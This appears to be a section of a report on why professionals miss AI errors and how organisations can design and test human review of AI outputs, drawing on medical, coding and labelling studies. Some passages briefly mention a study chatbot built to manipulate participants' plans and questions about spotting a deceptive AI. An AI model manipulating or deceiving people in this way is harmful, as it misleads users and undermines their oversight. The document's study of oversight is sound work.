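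## Why professionals miss AI errors

The participants in Liu and colleagues' study were lay people with little specialist knowledge to check the AI's predictions against. Professionals have much more, but they also accept many wrong outputs. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted, and a similar share of the omissions.

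Professionals who know that AI makes mistakes can still miss them. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The course did not prevent this, and without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether the course helped.

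In both experiments, as in most research on professionals, the researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on ordinary cases. This shows how professionals respond to bad advice, but not how they respond to a case outside the model's training range, which may also look strange to the professionals.

### A heart-sound system that got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice when an AI starts to fail. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, using an AI's recommendations.

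The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The edited recommendations were right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

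Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%).

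Half of the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer, a procedure called cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that this would help, but in the last block this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first.

The accuracy of the forcing group's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's advice, did not fall significantly over the four blocks, even when the sound and the picture no longer matched. Participants could still judge the sounds, but after seeing the advice they replaced some of their correct answers with wrong ones.

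Schlicker and colleagues suggest that, for oversight to succeed, the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants never achieved complementary performance, which means doing better than both the AI alone and people working unaided. In the first block, they scored 81%, below the AI's 90%. In the other three blocks, they beat the AI but did worse than unaided people.

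The study has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Participants worked in a laboratory, with no patient to examine or vital signs to consult. Nearly half had no professional experience, although experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the main cause because unaided accuracy stayed stable. The researchers also cannot tell whether the AI's errors or the mismatched pictures caused the results in the last block. A real malfunction might be subtler or more intermittent, and busy doctors might find it even harder to notice.

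### Nurses and misleading predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses usually did not reject an AI's wrong prediction, even when the data beside it contradicted it. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither.

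*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate. When the predictions were most misleading, participants did 96% to 120% worse than without AI, and consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The annotations did little to prevent this, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The screen showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, and annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, helping in some cases and harming in others.

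The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. Human oversight should have worked best on these cases because the reviewers knew enough to correct the AI, but a misleading prediction removed that advantage. An organisation therefore cannot assume that people and an AI will correct each other's mistakes just because they make different ones when tested separately. The study provides weaker evidence about experienced nurses, since only 12 participants were licensed.

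### Radiologists at three levels of experience

In an experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and saw a suggested rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

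*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar comparison, in which nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without an AI's marks. In some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) where there was none.

| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Scans rated clear without AI | Same scans rated clear with a false AI finding |
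|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies, but in the mammography experiment even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the aneurysm study, the false findings had no visible effect on the most experienced readers, but each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

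The mammography figures do not estimate how often radiologists make such errors at work. The AI was simulated, and Sánchez points out that it erred far more often than systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment also compared mammograms shown with correct suggestions to different mammograms shown with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the second group the radiologists would have rated correctly without the AI.

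### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested professionals on a real model's errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's prediction. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Such estimates matter because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold.

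The researchers had trained the model on one collection of breast-cancer images, but the experiment also used images from two other collections, one of which showed colorectal cancer. About half of the model's predictions were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to covariate shift between the collections. Unlike the heart-sound and mammography experiments, this one therefore exposed professionals to errors the model made on cases outside the range of its training.

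The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But it caused slightly more errors than it fixed at the threshold that mattered for the genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side, while only 29 estimates moved from wrong to right with the help of a correct prediction. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart.

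The 7% also understates how easily wrong advice swayed the experts, because the 560 estimates include those where the AI was right.

Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more common, with 19 in each condition. But the resulting estimates were less accurate under time pressure, missing the truth by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without a countdown. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance because there were so few cases.

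They also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI. If *I* is the expert's initial estimate, *A* is the AI's prediction and *F* is the final estimate, reliance is

R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its prediction. The average was 0.48 without a countdown and 0.54 with one, a statistically significant difference. Suppose an expert's initial estimate is 20%, which is correct, and the AI predicts 40%. Average reliance would bring the final estimate to 29.6% without a countdown and 30.8% with one. Both estimates are on the wrong side of the threshold. In this example, the AI's advice causes nearly all of the error, and the time pressure adds only 1.2 percentage points.

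### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to an initial piece of information. Rosbach and colleagues see anchoring in their results because experts' final estimates lay about halfway between their own first estimates and the AI's predictions. Experts still moved toward the AI's prediction when it was worse than their own estimate, though they moved less.

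Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate is often sensible when the two estimates are independent. Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about 50% as rational when advice is independent and well intentioned. But professionals make a mistake when they keep giving the advice that much weight while the model is outside its training range.

The heart-sound experiment is a stricter test of anchoring because participants in the forcing group had to answer before they saw the AI's answer. This did not help, and they still abandoned their own judgment. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore cannot be the whole explanation for reviewers' errors.

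The problem may not be specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount with both labels, which suggests that people defer to advice in general when they are unsure.

### Loss of vigilance

A reviewer who rarely finds an error may start to check less carefully, and may not return to careful checking when errors become common.

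Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who could program in Python, most of them at an intermediate level. Each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a defect that they missed. For example, one billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

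Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%) over the whole experiment. They fixed 12 of 24 when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. This could mean that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, since the second group had only six people. Chance probably made the drop look larger than it was, because a single correct task seems unlikely to push the rate so far below the overall 39%.

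Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check the code. They relied on the automatic checks alone for only six of the 43 hidden defects that remained. For 28, they ran further checks that did not expose the defect, such as repeating the example they had been given. For five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, and for four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A good test of the billing program would be to enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the balance came to zero, but someone who doesn't think of refunds will not find the error by rerunning the same example.

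According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking suggested that they paid less attention to these cases, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for slightly less time. These changes are small compared with the drop in sensitivity, so reduced attention is probably only part of the explanation. The readers may also have seen suspicious areas and dismissed them because the tool had not marked them.

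None of these experiments tested the effect of rare errors. The AI was wrong on 10% of heart sounds even in its best block, and on 30% of the mammograms in the main part of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The coding agent's first version was wrong in two-thirds of tasks. Professionals missed errors even though they were common. A reviewer who has seen months of correct outputs might do worse than these participants.

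### Doubt about one's own judgment

When an AI and a professional disagree, the professional has to decide which is more likely to be wrong. Schlicker and colleagues report that participants' confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI. In the forcing group, confidence in the initial answers was significantly lower by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI was not significantly lower until the fourth block. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants questioned themselves instead of the AI because its accuracy was advertised as 96%.

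The difference in timing is weak evidence for this. Over the whole experiment, trust and confidence after seeing the advice both fell by just over a third of a point on a five-point scale. A fall in trust was also harder to detect, because participants rated their trust only once every five sounds and these ratings varied much more from person to person.

A reviewer who believes the AI's advertised accuracy has good reason to defer to it. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 22.4% of cases. The AI is right in 0.192 / 0.224, or about 86%, of those disagreements. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, it is right in only 20% of them. The advertised figure usually no longer applies when a model is used outside its training range,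 and the doctor's mistake is then to rely on it.

The doctor could discover this by counting disagreements. At the advertised accuracy, the doctor and the AI should disagree on about two sounds in ten. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on about eight. If the advertised figure still held, the chance of eight or more disagreements in ten would be about 1 in 5,500. A single disagreement gives the doctor a reason to doubt their own judgment, but eight in ten are strong evidence that something has changed.

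Clinicians have difficulty counting an AI system's errors at work. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone independent had evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had seen its alerts one patient at a time, so they had little basis for judging its overall accuracy.

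Self-doubt can explain why a doctor gives up a correct answer, and the pathology results offer some support for this explanation. Experts who were less experienced or less confident in their unaided estimates relied more on the AI, though the link with confidence was small and barely reached statistical significance. The programming results do not fit this explanation, because participants seem to have been sure that the code was right. For 34 of the 43 hidden defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

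### Workload

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction required extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude towards AI also corrected fewer of them.

But professionals also miss errors when they have plenty of time. Participants in the heart-sound experiment could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through. In the pathology experiment, harmful changes were as common without the countdown as with it. Workload therefore seems to make over-reliance worse without being its main cause. However, a ten-second countdown is a poor imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of samples waiting, so these results may understate the effect of workload over a full day.

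### Loss of skill through disuse

Reviewers who rely on an AI for months may get worse at doing the task themselves. In his 2026 review, Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

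This result is worrying, but it does not prove that the doctors lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and differences in patients or season may explain some of the decline. The study also does not show whether the decline would last. If the doctors did lose skill, they would be less able both to work without the tool and to catch its errors.

Loss of skill cannot explain the errors in the heart-sound experiment. The experiment was too short for participants to forget how to listen to a heart, and their unaided accuracy held steady. Skill loss is a separate risk that builds over time, and it matters most outside the model's training range, where the reviewer may have to do the task without useful help from it.

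### When professionals resisted bad advice

Professionals rejected some of the AI's recommendations. In the second, third and fourth blocks of the heart-sound experiment, participants did better than the AI because they overrode some of its errors. Even in the fourth block, they answered correctly more than half the time. The pathologists followed the AI across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 estimates, and the most experienced aneurysm readers ignored its false findings.

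Mammogram readers also did better on healthy patients whom the AI had wrongly flagged. According to AuntMinnie, they correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, up from 21% without it. However, they may have been following the tool rather than resisting its errors. It gave each mark a suspicion score out of 100 and displayed scores as low as 10, and the low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged this case on their own, but only two did with the AI.

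Readers may find it easier to reject a false mark that an AI places on a scan than to notice a mark it failed to place, because a false mark gives them a particular place to check. Some still accept false marks, as inexperienced readers did when looking for aneurysms.

Resisting an AI can also be a mistake. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

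### Planted errors and out-of-range cases

Only one of these experiments clearly tested professionals on inputs outside a model's training range.

| Experiment | Source of the AI's errors | Out-of-range inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart sounds** (Schlicker and colleagues) | Researchers edited the advice | No, though the last block had mismatched sounds and pictures |
| **Mammogram ratings** (Dratsch and colleagues) | Researchers invented the advice | No |
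| **Hidden code defects** (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Researchers planted the defects | No |
| **Intensive-care cases** (Morey and colleagues) | Misleading predictions on past cases | Not established |
| **Mammogram eye-tracking** (AuntMinnie) | A commercial tool's own errors | Not established |
| **Tumour-cell estimates** (Rosbach and colleagues) | A real model's own errors | Yes, for images from other collections |

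Tests that plant errors in ordinary cases could underestimate or overestimate how well professionals catch AI errors in out-of-range cases. They could underestimate it because an ordinary mammogram with a wrong rating has nothing to suggest that the AI might be wrong, whereas a foreign receipt is visibly unusual. They could overestimate it because a radiologist usually knows how to read an ordinary mammogram but may not know how to read a rare one, and so would be less likely to reject wrong advice about it.

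The pathology experiment does not show which effect is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues compared reliance on good and bad predictions, but their main analysis did not compare images from the model's own training collection with images from the other collections. Researchers would need to make that comparison on cases of similar difficulty to find out whether professionals become more careful outside the training range.

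## Procedures that help reviewers, and how to test them

Participants in the heart-sound experiment could still judge the recordings, but they abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. An organisation can try to prevent this by changing what reviewers see, when they see it or whose answer counts. Most of these remedies help only while the AI is right often enough, so a procedure that works on domestic invoices may do harm on foreign receipts.

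### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking noticeably easier. In their five maze experiments, with a total of 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took little effort to use.

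For the invoice model, a good explanation in this sense would put the supplier's tax number next to the rule that applies to it. Showing reviewers where to look can also help in medicine. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a study in which an AI marked the area of a chest X-ray that its prediction was based on. Internal medicine and emergency doctors read the X-rays significantly better with the marks, while radiologists improved only slightly.

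A fluent argument for the AI's answer is riskier, because it can persuade people without giving them anything to check. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Laypeople's diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, the explanations help laypeople on average only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (13 × 0.62 ≈ 21 × 0.38). Physicians did not show this pattern, perhaps because they had more knowledge to check the explanations against.

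### Making reviewers answer first

Cognitive forcing can mean making reviewers answer before they see the AI's advice, or slowing them down in some other way, such as having them write a reply.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known positive result. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people explanations. But people tended to like and trust designs less when they performed better with them. The benefit was greatest for people with a high "need for cognition", who are inclined to think hard even when they don't have to. Reviewers who most need a push to check may therefore gain the least.

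Later results are less encouraging. Forcing did not help in the heart-sound experiment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing did not reduce the influence of a biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies. In its own experiment, 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Participants who got no warning followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. A warning at the right moment reduced this to 53.7%, but when participants also had to write a reply to the warning, it had no detectable benefit over no warning. With only 30 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

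These findings don't directly contradict the 2021 result. Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with explanations, which can increase over-reliance, whereas the heart-sound experiment compared it with plain advice. Forcing also makes people form a judgment but gives them no guidance on when to keep it. An organisation that uses it should record reviewers' initial and final answers. The procedure is doing harm if reviewers change right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

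### Independent judgments and a second reviewer

A stricter procedure doesn't let the reviewer revise the first answer. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) study one they call a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer.

For yes-or-no decisions, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI. The vote is right if both people are right, or if exactly one of them is right and the AI is too. If each person is right with probability u, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

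u² + 2u(1 − u)a

With u = 80%, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time when the AI's accuracy is 90%, which is better than either the AI or one person alone. When the AI's accuracy is 50%, the procedure is right exactly 80% of the time, so the AI adds nothing. When the AI's accuracy is below 50%, the procedure does worse than one person working alone.

Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and rearrest. The data contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The procedure was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements.

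| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Right answer if the first person saw the AI's advice and decided | Right answer if a second person decided |
|---|---|---|
| **AI was right** | 34% | 71% |
| **AI was wrong** | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not they should have. A second person often confirmed the AI's answer when it was right, but also often made the same mistake when it was wrong. The second-person procedure was therefore 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice on cases the AI got right, and 11.9 points less accurate on cases it got wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

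If those two differences stayed the same as the AI got worse, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%, which can easily happen outside the training range. An office that uses this procedure should have a way to exclude the AI's vote, for example by sending every handwritten foreign receipt to two people.

The procedure's results depend heavily on the second reviewer. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, an average first reviewer scored 9.7 points higher with a strong second reviewer than with AI advice, but 3.3 points lower with a weak one. This is a good reason to have senior staff settle disagreements. The procedure also fails when nobody can do the task well. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, and some forms of explained AI advice did better than the procedure.

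It also takes more work, because the first person has to do the whole task without help and disagreements required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The results are also simulated, because Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given alone. A senior bookkeeper who knows that every case is disputed may decide differently, just as clinicians behaved differently when a model deferred cases to them.

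### AI help for the reviewer

An AI can also help the reviewer judge a case, or software can choose between the reviewer's answer and the AI's. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions about general and scientific knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. More than 420 members of the public took part. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

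On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time. Software that chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was reached 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from chance.

The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so software that always chose correctly between their answers would have scored about 78%. The actual software achieved almost none of this possible gain because the AI's confidence poorly predicted its errors. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

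Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. This kind of help mostly made people more likely to agree with the AI when it was right, so it is of little use for catching the AI's errors.

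The other kind split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent people only those the AI was unsure of. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 on factual searches, but fell by 41.7 on a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy on deception was zero. For example, given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model produced small questions about gardening, and nobody was asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. An invoice assistant could fail in the same way if it had the bookkeeper check the date, total and tax but not whether the invoice was genuine.

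The participants were laypeople, and experts might have done much better on the science questions. Even so, an organisation should judge such a tool by how many AI errors it helps reviewers catch, because overall accuracy can rise while that number stays the same.

### Practice and warnings

Reviewers can practise on past cases that include known model errors. A bookkeeper might judge the model's outputs for 80 old foreign receipts, some right and some wrong, and see the correct account after each. This should teach the bookkeeper what the errors look like and how common they are.

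The evidence for such training is mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes on written cases, and a study in which training in forcing strategies did not help medical students. Neither study involved AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that medical students could not reliably tell whether an AI was improving their diagnoses or making them worse. The researchers recommend practice cases with AI followed by a teacher-led discussion, but this approach is untested.

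Training can help people judge their own performance more accurately without making them better at reviewing AI advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 249 people solved logic problems with AI advice. After a tutorial, participants who had misjudged their own performance assessed it with about a third less error. But the tutorial had no detectable effect on their accuracy when the AI was wrong (estimated change −1.4 points, plausible range −8.9 to +6.0).

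Specific warnings look more promising than general education about AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with medical tasks that warning people about AI errors and biases made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The chatbot experiment and the earlier work on labelling unfamiliar cases suggest the same. A warning also takes few resources, though the organisation has to know when to give it.

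### Limits on volume

A limit on the number of outputs per reviewer protects the time that every other remedy requires, because the more outputs a reviewer must check in the same hours, the less time each one gets. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting outputs quickly. There is less direct evidence for volume limits than for the other remedies.

Suppose a bookkeeper has 360 minutes a day to check invoices. A full check takes three minutes and catches 70% of errors, while a glance takes 30 seconds and catches 20%. The bookkeeper can fully check 120 invoices a day. If 300 arrive, the bookkeeper can fully check only 84 and glance at the other 216, so the average catch rate falls to 34% even though the bookkeeper is just as careful as before.

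The office could hire more reviewers, or it could direct the full checks to where the errors are. Suppose 60 of the 300 invoices are foreign and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 2% of the domestic ones. That makes about 17 errors a day. If reviewers choose invoices for a full check at random, they catch about six. If they start by fully checking all the foreign invoices, they catch between nine and ten in the same 360 minutes. But time alone won't solve the problem, as the pathology experiment showed.

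### Two standards of success

An organisation can judge these remedies by the two standards from the heart-sound study: outperforming the AI working alone, and doing no worse than the unaided reviewer. The two can conflict, as in the following example with invented figures.

| Who decides | Familiar cases correct | Out-of-range cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 96% | 50% |
| Reviewer alone | 80% | 80% |
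| Reviewer accepts the AI's answer unless it is plainly wrong | 97% | 55% |
| Reviewer keeps their own answer unless the AI provides new evidence | 90% | 80% |

The lenient procedure is more accurate than the AI on both kinds of case, but on out-of-range cases it is 25 points less accurate than the reviewer alone. The strict procedure never does worse than the reviewer alone, but on familiar cases it is six points less accurate than the AI. Overall, the lenient procedure is more accurate when fewer than about 22% of cases are out of range, and the strict procedure is more accurate above that share. If 10% of cases are out of range, the lenient procedure is 92.8% accurate and the strict one 89.0%. If 30% are, the figures are 84.4% and 87.0%.

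The right standard for a review procedure depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If it would let the AI decide everything, the reviewer has to improve on the AI's results to be worth the cost. If people did the work before the AI was introduced, and reviewers using the AI do worse than those people did unaided, the AI has made the service worse. An organisation should report both comparisons separately for familiar and out-of-range cases, because an average can hide a serious failure in the smaller group.

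People may become unable to outperform AI in some kinds of work. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI is consistently better than people, it also does better than people and AI together. If so, a reviewer in such work would lower average accuracy. The reviewer could still be worthwhile if the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they add, so the organisation should weigh errors by the harm they cause instead of just counting them.

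### Testing reviewers with good and bad AI

A test in which the AI performs well shows little about what will happen when it doesn't. Liu therefore proposes a stress test in which the organisation measures people's performance, lowers the quality of the AI's advice by a known amount, and then measures how far their performance falls and how much it recovers.

Liu illustrates this with existing data from 100 people who chose chess moves with an AI's help. For some of them, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after 20 of the 30 rounds. These players chose a good move 69.6% of the time just before the drop, 20.8% in the next five rounds and 32.8% in the last five. The two later figures are 30% and 47% of the first, so on average these players kept 38.5% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, which indicates that the bad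 advice caused the loss.

A stress test must also include good advice, because people can pass a test that contains only bad advice by ignoring the AI. In a study of art judgments that Liu reanalysed, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The correlation was weaker among dermatologists.

The test also needs reviewers' unaided answers to each case. In a trip-planning experiment, accuracy with wrong AI advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task, largely because some versions were harder. Accuracy before the advice varied almost as much, and the wrong advice lowered it by only 1.6 points on average. Without the unaided answers, these differences in difficulty could have been mistaken for differences in vulnerability to bad advice.

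An accounts office could run such a test on old invoices for which it already knows the correct accounts. Each bookkeeper would record an answer, see the AI's suggestion and then record a final answer. One batch would contain the usual share of wrong suggestions, and another would contain a much larger share, including real mistakes the model made on foreign receipts.

### Planting known errors in the work

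Reviewers may be more careful in a test than in their everyday work. To measure everyday performance, an organisation can plant outputs it knows to be wrong among the real ones and count how many they catch.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener has responded, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. The airport learns how often each screener detects each kind of threat, and screeners get regular practice on objects they almost never see in real bags. But screeners can come to recognise the pictures if the collection is small, and some pictures may look artificial. The method also tests only the threats that somebody thought to include.

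An organisation that reviews AI outputs can avoid some of these problems by planting the model's own past mistakes among them and replacing those mistakes regularly. If a reviewer accepts a planted error, the software must withdraw it before anyone acts on it, for example by paying an invoice. In a hospital, using old cases in a separate session would be safer than putting false findings in a current patient's record. Reviewers should know that some outputs are planted, but not which ones.

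The planted errors should also be rare. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, a 2024 experiment on AI-assisted writing about human resources, put invented facts into half of its eight tasks. That is efficient for research, but a reviewer who finds an error in every second output will soon start looking for them. Even rare planted errors may make reviewers more vigilant. That is good for safety, but the measured catch rate may not last if the planting stops.

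### How many planted errors are enough

If p is the expected catch rate and m is the acceptable margin of error, the number of planted errors needed for 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Suppose the office expects its reviewers to catch about 70% of errors and wants to know the true rate to within 10 percentage points. It needs 3.84 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.01, or 81 planted errors. Halving the margin to five points requires about four times as many, 323. If the office doesn't know what rate to expect, it should assume a rate of 50%, which gives the largest number, 97 for a 10-point margin.

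With two planted errors a day, one bookkeeper would take about two months to reach 81. Ten bookkeepers together would take less than a week, but each would have seen only about eight, so the margin of error for an individual would be around 32 points, far too wide to judge anyone's work. The margin for the whole office would also be somewhat wider than 10 points, because reviewers differ and their results are not fully independent.

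The office needs 81 planted errors of each kind it wants to measure, such as 81 in foreign receipts and another 81 in domestic invoices. To measure a change in the catch rate to within 10 points, for example after a new training course, it needs about 162 planted errors before the change and 162 after it. Even a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors in a test could still be missing up to 10% of such errors.

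Planted errors measure only the catch rate. To estimate how often reviewers reject correct outputs (the false-alarm rate), the office must also track outputs it knows to be correct. If it expects a rate of 5% and wants a margin of error of two percentage points, it needs 457 correct outputs. These are easy to find, but someone has to confirm that they are correct without relying on the AI or the reviewer.

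## Challenging, overriding and stopping the system

A reviewer passes a planted-error test by noticing the error, but in real work, noticing an error prevents harm only if the reviewer also changes what happens next.

### What turns a doubt into an action

Suppose a bookkeeper suspects that the invoice model has put a foreign receipt in the wrong account, and the office's software will file the quarterly tax return in an hour. The bookkeeper needs the authority to change the account and a screen that allows the change. They also need time to look into the receipt, the skill to find the right account, and the willingness to overrule the model. The correction must then reach the tax return before the software files it.

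According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must understand that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. If either condition fails, the error goes through. A bookkeeper who recognises half of the wrong outputs but can correct only 60% of those in time prevents only 30% of the errors. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a reviewer may have permission to disagree but lack the time, information or opportunity to do it properly.

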